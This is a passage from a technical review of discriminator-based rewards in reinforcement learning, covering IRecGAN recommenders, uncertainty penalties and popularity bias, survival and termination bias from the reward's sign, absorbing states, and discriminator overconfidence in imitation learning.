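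In IRecGAN's formula the effect begins when r falls below −1/3, where the bracket turns negative. Rewards from purchases never fall that low, so the problem does not affect the published experiments, but it would affect a service that counted refunds or complaints as losses. Shifting the rewards so that the worst outcome counts as zero can remove the bonus, but the weight still shrinks the difference between a harmful list and a harmless one. That difference is ten times smaller at q = 0.05 than at q = 0.5, so the agent learns slowly which unfamiliar lists to avoid. Subtracting a separate penalty for unfamiliarity avoids both effects.

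### The bias analysis

Bai and colleagues also analyse how well their weighted rewards estimate the agent's true value, meaning the total reward it would earn from real users. Their estimate mixes simulated and logged sessions:

estimate = λ₁ · E_simulated[ D · r̂ ] + λ₂ · E_logged[ r ]

The shares λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1, r̂ is the reward that the user model predicts, and both averages cover the rewards at all steps of a session. For any session, let p be its probability in the logs, g its probability when the agent meets the user model, and π its probability when the agent meets real users. Three errors can then enter:

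Δ = r̂ − r,  δ₁ = 1 − π/g,  δ₂ = 1 − π/p

The first is the user model's error about rewards, the second its error about behaviour, and the third the difference between the new agent's sessions and the logged ones. A little algebra turns the discriminator's weight into these terms. Relative to sessions with real users, the simulated part of the estimate has a weight of

λ₁ / (2 − δ₁ − δ₂)

If all three errors are zero, this is λ₁/2 when it should be λ₁, so the whole estimate is too low by half the simulated share. With one simulated session for every ten logged ones, λ₁ is 1/11 and the shortfall is about 4.5%.

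According to the paper's appendix, the estimate is biased low even at a perfect match, and doubling the weight would penalise unfamiliar sequences too heavily. However, doubling every weight would not change the ratio between the weights of familiar and unfamiliar simulated sessions. The bias does little damage, because lowering every value by the same percentage does not change which policy looks best.

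A more serious difficulty is that δ₂ is zero only if the agent's sessions with real users are distributed exactly like the logged ones, in which case the agent could not have improved on the old recommender. Bai and colleagues count it as an advantage that the realism reward draws the agent towards the data and so reduces δ₂. This makes the estimate more accurate, but partly by limiting the change that the estimate is supposed to measure. The logged part of the formula does not reflect a change either, because it is the average reward in the logs, which is the same for every agent.

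### A weight that corrects the simulator

*Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) weights generated samples by the density ratio D/(1 − D), the standard statistical weight for making averages over simulated samples agree with averages over real ones. At a perfect match, D is 0.5 and this weight is 1, so samples are not discounted. At D = 0.05 the weight is 0.053, almost the same as D. Using D itself as the weight therefore discounts very unfamiliar sequences about correctly and familiar ones too much.

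Grover and colleagues found that dividing each weight by the batch total worked best. This would correct IRecGAN's shortfall, since sessions that all scored 0.5 would each get an equal share of the full weight. But it would also remove the caution from a batch in which every session was unfamiliar, because only the relative sizes of the scores would affect the weights.

They tested their weights on three simulated robots, using a learned model of each robot's movements to predict how much reward a policy would earn. For HalfCheetah, the true reward was 242, and the model predicted 204 without the weights and 218 with them. For HumanoidStandup, the true reward was 14,170, and the weights raised the prediction from 8,417 to 9,372. Over all three robots, the weights cut the error by about half. They also made the estimates noisier, because the weight for a whole trajectory is the product of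 100 separate weights.

In the robot work, the discriminator received a state, an action and the next state, and real and simulated examples differed only in the next state. Its score therefore measured the simulator's mistakes, not the policy's choices. IRecGAN's discriminator receives both the recommended lists and the user's responses, so a low score can mean that the simulated user behaved oddly, that the agent chose an unusual list, or both, and it penalises the agent in every case. A recommender could copy the robot design by comparing real and simulated responses to the same list, but the discriminator would have no real response to compare for a list absent from the logs.

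### The case for a discount

Some discount is still sensible, because a user model is least reliable where it has the least data. Suppose a shop has shown each of 1,000 obscure items ten times, each with a true purchase rate of 2%. By luck alone, about 16 of them will have sold at least twice, giving them an apparent rate of 20% or more. An agent that looks for the highest predicted reward will pick those 16. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the central problem of training from logs, because a system that maximises predicted values favours the overestimated ones and the errors compound over a session.

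The usual remedy in this field is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Gao and colleagues restate an established result that if the penalty is at least as large as the gap between predicted and true value, the trained policy earns at least as much as any other policy minus twice that other policy's average penalty. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any good policy whose actions the logs cover well. Multiplying the reward by a weight does not automatically meet this condition on the penalty, because the amount subtracted depends on the predicted reward and is zero where that prediction is zero.

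Experiments also support this caution. According to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023), Jeunen and Goethals trained reward models on datasets from a range of simulated conditions and compared policies based on the best estimate with policies based on a lower confidence bound. The lower bound is the estimate minus an allowance for uncertainty. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) says their use of the lower bound gave a robust increase in recommendation performance, and extends the method from single items to ranked lists.

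### Results in a simulator

Bai and colleagues first tested IRecGAN on artificial users. Their simulator has 10 states and 50 items, and each item has a random reward between 0 and 1 in each state. The agent recommends ten items, and the simulator picks one, with higher-reward items more likely to be picked. The picked item's reward is the probability that the session continues. The agent earns 1 each time it does.

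They produced logs with three older recommenders. The first chose items at random, the second always showed the ten best for the current state, and the third chose at random among the very best items and some moderately good ones. The logs held 200 to 10,000 sessions. The comparison included the user model alone, with and without adversarial training, and an agent trained only on the logs.

IRecGAN earned the highest average reward in three of the four reported settings. In the fourth, which had 10,000 sessions of random recommendations, the adversarially trained user model did better. An appendix corrects the plotted figures, so small differences deserve little weight.

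These settings do not test whether IRecGAN misses good recommendations that are unlike the logs, because all three older recommenders showed the best items at least some of the time. When the logs contain only the best lists, rewarding resemblance to the logs also rewards quality. A harder test would have used an older recommender that never showed some of the best items.

In another experiment, closer to practice, the agent alternated between 200 sessions of direct contact with the simulator and a round of training on the sessions it had collected. IRecGAN improved faster than an agent that reused the same data without a discriminator. Here the discount on unusual lists can be temporary, because once the agent has shown such a list, it becomes part of the log and counts in full. But the agent has to show the list first, and Bai and colleagues report that their models tended to repeat items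 already known to be good, which left the others with fewer chances, and that IRecGAN only partly corrected this.

### Reranking real lists

The second test used real shopping sessions from CIKM Cup 2016, a data-mining competition. Bai and colleagues used about 65,000 sessions for training and 1,720 for testing, with 40,000 candidate items. Each model reordered the lists that users had seen, and the researchers measured the percentage of clicked items among the top ten and in first place.

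| Model | Top ten (%) | First place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User model | 32.89 | 8.20 |
| User model with adversarial training | 33.42 | 8.55 |
| Agent, logs only | 33.28 | 6.25 |
| Agent, logs with importance sampling | 28.13 | 4.61 |
| Agent, logs and simulated sessions, no discriminator | 34.12 | 6.44 |
| IRecGAN | 35.06 | 6.79 |

IRecGAN had the best result for the top ten. It beat the agent that used simulated sessions without a discriminator, which is the fairest comparison, by 0.94 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the better user model and some from the weighting of rewards, but the experiment does not separate the two. The agent with importance sampling, which reweights logged sessions by probability ratios, did much worse. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, which is a practical argument for a weight that cannot exceed 1.

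Both user models score higher than IRecGAN on the top-ranked item, with 8.55% and 8.20% against 6.79%. A likely reason is that the test measures only clicks, which the user models learn to predict, while the agent gets its largest reward for purchases.

The test also cannot show whether the discount made the agent miss good new items. If training had taught IRecGAN to avoid an excellent item that the old recommender never showed, IRecGAN's precision would be the same, because that item appears on none of the logged lists. The logs hold a user's true response only for items the user saw, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Explicit User-Item Interactions Modeling* (2018) treats its own offline evaluation as a form of reranking.

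The same trouble affects a more common test, in which a model predicts the next item in a log. Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019), in *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, point out that a live recommender has a different task, which is to get the user to interact with something it recommends. They show in simulation that records of what the system recommended, and whether the user clicked, are a better guide to live performance. Even those records don't show how users would have responded to an item that the system had no chance of recommending. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) argues that next-item tests miss the benefits expected of reinforcement learning and hide serious faults in some agents. *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning* agrees that such tests measure accuracy on a single step,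 whereas these agents are meant to do well over a whole session.

Bai and colleagues therefore have some evidence that IRecGAN orders familiar items well, but no evidence from real users about how well it orders unfamiliar ones. One conference reviewer thought it unclear how promising the method was for live use. None of the three reviews mentions the discount on simulated sessions.

### Caution and popular items

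Later work on recommenders gives a better idea of how caution affects novelty, although it studies uncertainty penalties instead of discriminator scores. Gao and colleagues were concerned with the Matthew effect, in which popular items become more popular because the system keeps recommending them. A user model has the most data on popular items, so its predictions for them are the least uncertain, and an uncertainty penalty falls mainly on less popular items.

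The experiments used KuaiRec, a short-video dataset in which 1,411 users watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the true response to almost any recommendation is known. A simulated user left when the recommender repeated a category within a short window, and sessions lasted at most 30 videos. As the penalty grew, the reward per video rose, but so did the share of recommendations from the most popular categories. The cautious policy earned 0.89 per video, compared with 0.77 for a policy without the penalty, but its sessions were shorter (12.8 videos instead of 15.6) and its total reward was slightly lower (11.4 instead of 12.0). On a second dataset, KuaiRand, the penalty changed very little.

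Their own method, DORL, keeps the uncertainty penalty and adds a bonus for reaching situations where the old recommender had shown a wide variety of items. On KuaiRec this raised the total reward to 20.5, almost entirely through longer sessions. Much of that gain depends on how the simulated users behave. When Gao and colleagues made them more tolerant of repetition, other methods overtook DORL.

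They also found, in large logs of video viewing and music listening, that people who saw or heard more repeated content on a given day were less likely to return the next day, even among people with similar levels of activity. This is only a correlation, and repetition is not quite the same as popularity.

Zhang and Liu (2024), in *ROLeR*, disagree about the main cause of poor results. They argue that neither caution nor exploration helps much while the predicted rewards are inaccurate. ROLeR replaces the user model's prediction with the average response of similar users in the logs. They also trained a reference policy on the true rewards from the test environment, which no real recommender would have. These are the results on KuaiRec:

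| Policy | Total reward | Reward per video | Videos per session | Share from popular categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% |
| DORL | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 1.23 | 27.0 | 44% |
| True rewards | 36.7 | 1.56 | 23.6 | 56% |

The policy with the true rewards recommended popular categories more often than the cautious policy did, and still earned the most. Videos are often popular because people like them, so a policy that recommends many popular videos is not necessarily missing good alternatives. Zhang and Liu suggest keeping the share of popular videos below 50%, but their reference policy exceeds that. A more direct measure would count how often a policy passes over an unpopular video that the user would have enjoyed, and KuaiRec's nearly complete records would allow this.

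Zhang and Liu also compared adding with multiplying. They measured uncertainty as the distance d between a user and the most similar users in the logs, then either subtracted a multiple of d from the reward or multiplied the reward by 1 − d. Subtraction did better on KuaiRec, and multiplication did slightly better on the other three datasets: 13.5 against 13.3 for KuaiRand, 76.2 against 74.8 for the shopping dataset Coat, and 68.4 against 67.0 for Yahoo's music ratings. Multiplying by a constant divided by d, which falls much more steeply at small distances, gave the worst results on every dataset. The shape of the weight seems to matter more than the choice between a sum and a product, at least when rewards are never negative, as in all four datasets. The comparison is also of limited use for judging novelty, because d describes the user and is the same for every item the user might see.

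Later methods keep this caution but try to apply it more selectively. *DARLR* (2025) notes that sparse logs make it hard to set the right degree of caution, and reduces its penalty when the users it draws on are similar to the current user and different from one another. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) combines its treatment of uncertainty with a separate incentive for diversity, whose weight changes during training.

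A discriminator's score should affect popular items differently from an uncertainty penalty, which stays low for a popular item however often the policy recommends it. An ideal discriminator that is updated as the policy changes penalises items the policy recommends more often than they appear in the logs, which works against the Matthew effect. But the logged frequencies come from the old recommender, so the score also preserves that system's biases, including its bias against items it rarely showed. Freezing the discriminator removes even the correction for over-recommendation, because a popular item's score no longer falls as the policy repeats it.

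## How the sign of the reward produces loops and early endings

The total reward a policy gets from a discriminator often depends on how long the episode lasts. A walking robot's episode ends when the robot falls, and a robot arm's ends when the arm completes its task, so the policy has some control over how many rewards it collects. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed that the usual reward formulas favour either long or short episodes in such tasks, whatever the discriminator has learned. They traced this bias to the value that training programs assign to the time after an episode ends.

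### The implicit zero

In reinforcement learning, a policy maximises the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The sum stops when the episode ends. This is mathematically the same as moving into an absorbing state, which the policy can never leave and which earns zero at every step.

A person who writes a reward by hand can choose values that suit the zero reward given after a sequence ends, but with a discriminator, the formula fixes the range. The reward −log(1−D) is never negative, so the policy gains by putting off the end, whereas log D is never positive, so the policy gains by stopping early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls these survival bias and termination bias. The plain score D also has survival bias.

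The biases can be large. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and returns 0.5 for every step. Under −log(1−D), each step gives a reward of 0.69, so an endless episode with γ = 0.99 has a discounted total of 69. Under log D, the same episode totals −69. A robot that falls over at once might end the episode after one very unrealistic step with D = 0.01, for a total of −4.6. Falling would give a lower total than walking on only if D for that step were below about 10⁻³⁰.

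Neither bias arises when all episodes have the same length, because adding a constant to every step's reward then adds the same amount to every episode. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that the link between reward formulas and divergences depends on this condition. The biases also don't arise when the discriminator gives one score to a whole answer, as in Damani and colleagues' work on language models, because a longer answer does not collect more scores.

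### A loop that earns more than the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has two states, 1 and 2, and a goal that ends the episode. State 1 leads only to state 2, which leads either to the goal or back to state 1. The expert goes straight to the goal (1 → 2 → goal), while a looping policy goes back once (1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → goal).

Let a be the reward for the step from 1 to 2, and b the reward for the step from 2 to the goal. The expert never steps back from 2 to 1, so an ideal discriminator gives that step D = 0, and its reward under −log(1−D) is zero. The two returns are

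expert: a + γb

loop: a + γ·0 + γ²a + γ³b

The loop earns less than the expert only if γ²a + γ³b < γb, which simplifies to

a < b · (1 − γ²)/γ

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.0201·b, so the expert's route has the higher return only if the reward for its first step is less than about 2% of the reward for its last step.

The ideal scores come from how often each step occurs in the expert's episode and in the looping one.

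| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping policy's steps | D | −log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

The limit on a is 2% of 1.10, or 0.022, and a is 0.69, about 31 times too high. In total the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop 2.44. (The paper prints the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The choice of base multiplies both by the same factor, so the loop wins either way.)

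The discriminator correctly scores the step back as fake, but the step still increases the policy's return. A reward of zero doesn't reduce the reward already collected, and the step returns the policy to a state where it can collect 0.69 again. The only drawback is a two-step delay in the final reward, which lowers its discounted value by 0.02. With these scores, the expert's route would have the higher return only if γ were below 0.73, and at that discount a reward ten steps away counts for less than 5% of its value.

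Retraining the discriminator hardly helps. If the policy loops n times in every episode, the step to the goal becomes rarer in its output, and the ideal reward for that step rises to log(n + 2). The step from 1 to 2 still makes up half of both sets, so its reward stays at 0.69. Going straight to the goal becomes the better choice only when log(n + 2) exceeds 34.5, which takes nearly 10¹⁵ loops per episode.

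Jena and colleagues reach a similar result for a longer task. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and zero for anything else. A policy that follows the expert until the last step, then alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, gets at least as much discounted reward as the expert whenever the discount factor γ is 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99, the loop gives about 50 times the reward for finishing.

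### Good results without a working discriminator

If the sign of the reward matters this much, a policy might do well on some tasks without a discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the policy scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning. Part of a good score on Hopper may therefore come from the reward formula's survival bonus rather than from imitation.

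The bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. In a second simulation, an arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations by controlling the arm through a virtual-reality headset. With −log(1−D) as the reward, the policy failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, because it could keep collecting rewards by staying near the recorded states without completing the task.

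### A learned reward for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to have the discriminator score the absorbing state as well. Their program adds one extra number to every state, which is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 otherwise. When an episode reaches a true ending, the program adds a step into the absorbing state and another from that state to itself. It does this for the demonstrations and the policy's episodes alike. The discriminator can then learn whether experts tend to end their episodes, and the value of a final step becomes

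r(last step) + γ · r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

The program could use this formula directly in the training target, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the critic, the network that predicts future reward, learned the value over repeated updates.

In the three-state task, the absorbing state now makes up a third of the expert's steps and a fifth of the looping policy's. The ideal score for that state is 0.625, which gives a reward of 0.98 per step forever. From state 2, going straight to the goal is worth 98.1, while looping once first is worth 96.7, because the loop replaces two steps that earn 0.98 each with one that earns nothing and one that earns 0.61. On a walking task, the absorbing state gets a low reward instead if the policy often falls, because experts rarely fall and the state is therefore rare in the demonstrations.

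With this change, the policy quickly learned to imitate on the arm tasks, even though the human demonstrations were noisy. The problem also occurs in methods without a discriminator. IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns the value of actions directly from demonstrations, also treated the absorbing state as worth zero, and *LS-IQ* (2023) found that this kept IQ-Learn's policy from reaching the goal consistently.

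Jena and colleagues identified a weakness in this remedy. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so a policy that ends its episodes as often as the expert gets the same reward there whether it succeeded or failed. The discriminator can still give the final wrong action a low score. But if each of the other steps earns 0.69, that one action reduces a total reward of 69 by only 0.69, or 1%, which is easy to miss in noisy training. One fix would be to use a separate absorbing state for each kind of ending, but the environment would have to report which kind had occurred. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *RAPID* with a fast-flying drone, whose episodes can end at the goal or in a collision. They built on a method related to IQ-Learn and adapted its handling of absorbing states for high-speed flight.

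### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, a reward that can take either sign, such as the log ratio log D − log(1−D). They call this a neutral reward. In the three-state task, the penalty for the step back would then be unlimited instead of zero. Their general argument again assumes a perfect discriminator, which now gives +R for an expert action and −R for any other. The policy has to take a wrong action to begin a loop, and discounting makes the +R for the right action that follows too small to offset the −R. Ending early through a wrong action also turns the last +R into −R.

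The experiments to test this used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the episode ends when the blue door opens, but the policy should open the red one first. In DistShift, it ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives the share of episodes in which the policy succeeded. The rows with D fixed at 0.5 used no demonstrations.

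| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −log(1−D), D fixed at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Log ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

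The positive reward failed on every task, and its episodes ran to the time limit. A constant penalty solved the Empty task perfectly without any demonstrations, which matches the Hopper result. The log ratio's lead over log D is less certain, because each figure comes from 60 episodes by three trained policies, and the lead is two to seven episodes on the tasks with several endings.

The low scores for the learned absorbing state also need to be interpreted with some caution. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and they suspect that its learning of the absorbing state's reward was unstable. Their version also scored low on DoorKey, which has only one ending, so confusion between endings can't explain all of the low scores.

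Neutral rewards have a more basic problem on tasks where the policy should keep the episode going. With an ideal discriminator, the log ratio averages zero at best over the policy's own output. Early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's steps from the expert's, nearly every step has a negative reward, so the policy can increase its return by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noticed that policies trained this way often finish early instead of imitating the expert. Jena and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the policy can already get +R by acting like the expert, which an untrained policy seldom does.

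Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found the same weakness on six standard control tasks. These are some of the results with GAIL and five demonstrations, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
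| D | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Log ratio | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

All four formulas work on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. On the other four tasks, a fall ends the episode, and only the formulas whose rewards are never negative do well. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought. But none of the six tasks rewards an early finish, so survival bias could only help or make no difference.

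A positive reward is not enough by itself. Wang also tried e raised to the power D, which gives a reward of at least 1 for every step, but it scored only 0.24 on Walker2d and failed on Ant. Wang's explanation is that even very unlikely steps receive too much reward early in training. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the log ratio did poorly with PPO, which learns only from recent episodes, but very well with TD3, which also reuses old ones.

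### The comparison by Orsini and colleagues

Small experiments can easily mislead because so many design choices interact. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. They compared reward formulas by the 95th percentile of each formula's scores, which is about the best score a researcher could expect after trying 13 random settings of the other choices.

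In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and end when a simulated robot falls over or a robot hand drops a pen. Without the absorbing state, −log(1−D) did much better on these tasks than the log ratio or log D. With the absorbing state, its advantage disappeared. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent learning without the absorbing state came from the reward's bias, not from imitating the expert. These results are stronger evidence than Hopper alone because they cover several tasks and many settings, and include each formula with and without the absorbing state.

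With the absorbing state in place, the log ratio did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, and log D was only slightly behind. With human demonstrations, −log(1−D) did best, but Orsini and colleagues had only two such tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. The demonstrators chose when to stop, but the policy always had to act for 200 steps, so it could not match the demonstrations exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a formula with a bounded divergence works better when training cannot remove a mismatch.

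The study provides little evidence on whether survival bias causes failures, because longer episodes go with better behaviour on all five variable-length tasks. A policy that delays finishing therefore never performs worse for it. The evidence that survival bias causes failures still comes mainly from the arm tasks and the grid worlds.

### Tests in 2025

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* retested the older reward formulas while searching for a new one. On the simulated robots, Chirra and colleagues fixed every episode at 1,000 steps, and the log ratio did slightly better than −log(1−D). On the miniature games, they let episodes end naturally because fixing the length had made performance much worse. Both the log ratio and log D did poorly on these games. They think this is likely because mostly negative rewards encourage the policy to end the game.

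The discovered formula lies between 0 and 1, so it also has survival bias. This bias cannot explain its advantage over −log(1−D), which is also never negative, but it probably suits games where the player has to stay alive. None of the formula's tests covers a task that the policy should finish quickly, where this kind of reward would probably produce loops.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) reports termination bias in simulated traffic. The vehicles learn from recordings of real drivers with the log ratio as the reward, and a vehicle's episode ends if it crashes or leaves the road. The discriminator is usually right, so the average reward is negative and a vehicle can avoid further negative rewards by crashing. An earlier version of the system added 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues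 point out that the right offset depends on the discriminator, because a more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, which leave the vehicle less reason to avoid a crash. They therefore recalculate the offset in each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

The two offsets were compared on the same driving model. On one dataset, the adaptive offset reduced the share of vehicles colliding with other vehicles from 1.09% to 0.67%, and the average error in final position fell slightly, from 7.86 to 7.79 metres. On the other dataset, collisions fell from 1.38% to 0.70%, but the position error rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres.

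Adding a constant to the reward gives the vehicles a bonus for staying on the road, because a crash shortens the episode. According to the paper, the constant encourages survival without changing which behaviour is best by the discriminator's standard, but that would be true if all episodes had the same length. At the target used for the second dataset, 33 per step, the total reward for a full 50-step episode is about 600 after discounting. In the paper's tests of different targets, higher targets generally made the vehicles crash less, but on the first dataset, targets above 9 also left them farther from where the real drivers had gone.

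## When the score is only an estimate

The loops and early endings described above occur even with an ideal discriminator. A trained discriminator adds its own errors because it learns from a limited set of real and generated sequences and must extrapolate to the rest. The ideal formula is little help when the policy's output barely overlaps with the data, because nearly everything the policy produces then has an ideal score of zero. The formula gives no score for a sequence unlike both the data and the policy's output so far.

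### Perfect separation

Suppose a discriminator scores a walking robot only by its speed x. Real steps have speeds between 1.2 and 1.8 metres per second, and the policy's steps have speeds between 0.2 and 0.8. A simple classifier, logistic regression, gives D = sigmoid(w(x − 1)), where w sets how steeply the score rises. Because a speed of 1 separates the real steps from the policy's, a larger w always fits better, and w keeps growing as training continues.

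| Speed (m/s) | Found in | D at w = 5 | D at w = 50 | Log ratio at w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | policy's steps | 0.02 | 0.00 | −40 |
| 0.8 | policy's steps | 0.27 | 0.00 | −10 |
| 1.5 | real steps | 0.92 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 3.0 | neither | 0.99995 | 1.00 | 100 |

At w = 5, the policy earns more reward for walking at 0.8 than at 0.2, so it learns to speed up. At w = 50, it earns almost no reward at either speed, even though 0.8 is much closer to the data.

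Arjovsky and Bottou argue that this kind of separation is normal. An image generator turns a short list of random numbers into a large number of pixels, so its outputs form a thin surface inside the space of all possible images. Real images probably lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces can cross, but usually only along an even thinner set, just as two sheets of paper cross along a line. If each distribution is spread continuously over its surface, the crossing has probability zero under both, so a perfect discriminator still exists. The exception is when the surfaces line up exactly over some stretch, but an arbitrarily small random shift would destroy that alignment.

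The perfect discriminator is also flat at almost every point of both surfaces. An image generator learns from the slope of the score, so a flat score gives it no signal. In Arjovsky and Bottou's frozen-generator experiment, the generator's gradient under log(1 − D) shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates. Under log D, the gradient grew but was so noisy that following it made the images worse.

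A policy rewarded with the score needs no slope, only different scores for different samples. A discriminator made of flat steps would give an image generator nothing to follow, but it could still train a policy if better samples stood on higher steps. The trouble with perfect separation is that all the policy's samples stand on the same step. If each one earns the same reward c, the average update is

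E[ c · ∇ log π ] = c · ∇ Σ π = 0

because the policy's probabilities π always sum to one. What remains is sampling noise, plus the preference for longer or shorter episodes that comes from the sign of c.

The reward formula can preserve some of the lost information. In the table, the log ratio still separates 0.2 from 0.8 at w = 50, when D no longer does. But the order is right only because the log ratio is linear in speed. A flexible network could swap the two speeds' log ratios, −10 and −40, with almost no increase in training loss, since it would still classify both correctly.

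The argument about surfaces does not apply to text, because a language model usually gives every possible sequence some probability. But long texts sampled from the model almost never match recorded ones, so a large discriminator can still separate the two sets by memorising them. In robot control, *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) describes the problem as most likely early in training and especially harmful on tasks such as walking over rough ground, where the policy has to explore. Some of the methods it surveys replace the classifier with a score based on the Wasserstein distance, which keeps changing as two separate distributions approach each other.

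### Scores beyond both samples

The last row of the table shows a different error. No step in either sample has a speed of 3 metres per second, yet the discriminator scores such a step as more realistic than an ordinary real one, because the fitted line continues past the data.

Larger networks behave in much the same way. Many are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line leading outwards eventually enters a last region and stays there. In that region the log ratio changes at a constant rate along the line, so D approaches 1 or 0 unless the rate is zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these classifiers are almost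 always highly confident far enough along such a line. A discriminator may therefore be confident that a strange sequence is real or that it is fake, depending on the slope of the log ratio in that region, which the training data did not determine.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that confidence cannot grow without limit when the inputs are bounded, as the angles of a robot's joints are. But the bounds would have to be tight to help. Even if the robot's top speed were 3 metres per second, the discriminator would still give that speed a score of 0.99995.

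The discriminator therefore may not penalise unfamiliar sequences. Retraining can correct a score that is too high, because once the policy has walked at 3 metres per second, those steps become negative examples. A network with enough units can then score both slow and fast steps low. But retraining covers only the movements the policy has tried. Speed can be wrong in only two directions, too slow or too fast, while a body with dozens of joints can move wrongly in a huge number of ways. If the discriminator is frozen, its errors remain, and a policy trained hard against it is likely to find them.

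Hein and colleagues' remedy was to train the classifier to have low confidence away from the data. But for a discriminator, low confidence means a score near 0.5, which is also what a perfect match gets. The method in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) looks more useful here. It adds an extra class whose probability exceeds the others' far from the training data. A discriminator with the classes "real", "generated" and "neither" would then give a sequence far from the data a low probability of being real. The guarantee applies only at such distances, so it would not cover a sequence that is only slightly wrong.

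### Adversarial motion priors

The most detailed evidence on how real discriminators behave comes from humanoid motion. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained simulated characters with a reward that adds a task term, such as progress towards a target, to a style term from a discriminator, which they call an adversarial motion prior (AMP). The reference data are motion clips, which record how a body moved but not the forces that moved it, so the discriminator takes two consecutive states as input. Each state is described by joint angles, velocities and the positions of hands and feet.

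Its output d is not a probability. It learns by least squares to return 1 for a real transition and −1 for one of the policy's, and the style reward is

r = max[ 0, 1 − 0.25 · (d − 1)² ]

The discriminator's ideal output is d = 2D − 1, which makes the reward 1 − (1 − D)². The reward is 0.75 when the policy matches the data perfectly and zero for a transition that only the policy produces.

Peng and colleagues chose least squares because the usual loss passes the discriminator's output through a sigmoid, which flattens out when the discriminator is confident. With least squares, a small difference in d just above −1 produces an equal difference in reward, whereas a sigmoid would shrink it to almost nothing. But a least-squares discriminator that separates the samples perfectly still gives every policy transition d = −1 and a reward of zero, which leaves the policy without guidance.

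The formula also gives some protection against extrapolation, because the reward falls again when d rises above 1 and reaches zero at d = 3. In the walking example, with speeds spread evenly over the two ranges, the least-squares line is d = 1.79(x − 1). The reward is then almost 1 at 1.5 metres per second, 0.85 at 2 and zero at 3. But if a network's output levelled off at 1, all speeds above that point would receive the full reward.

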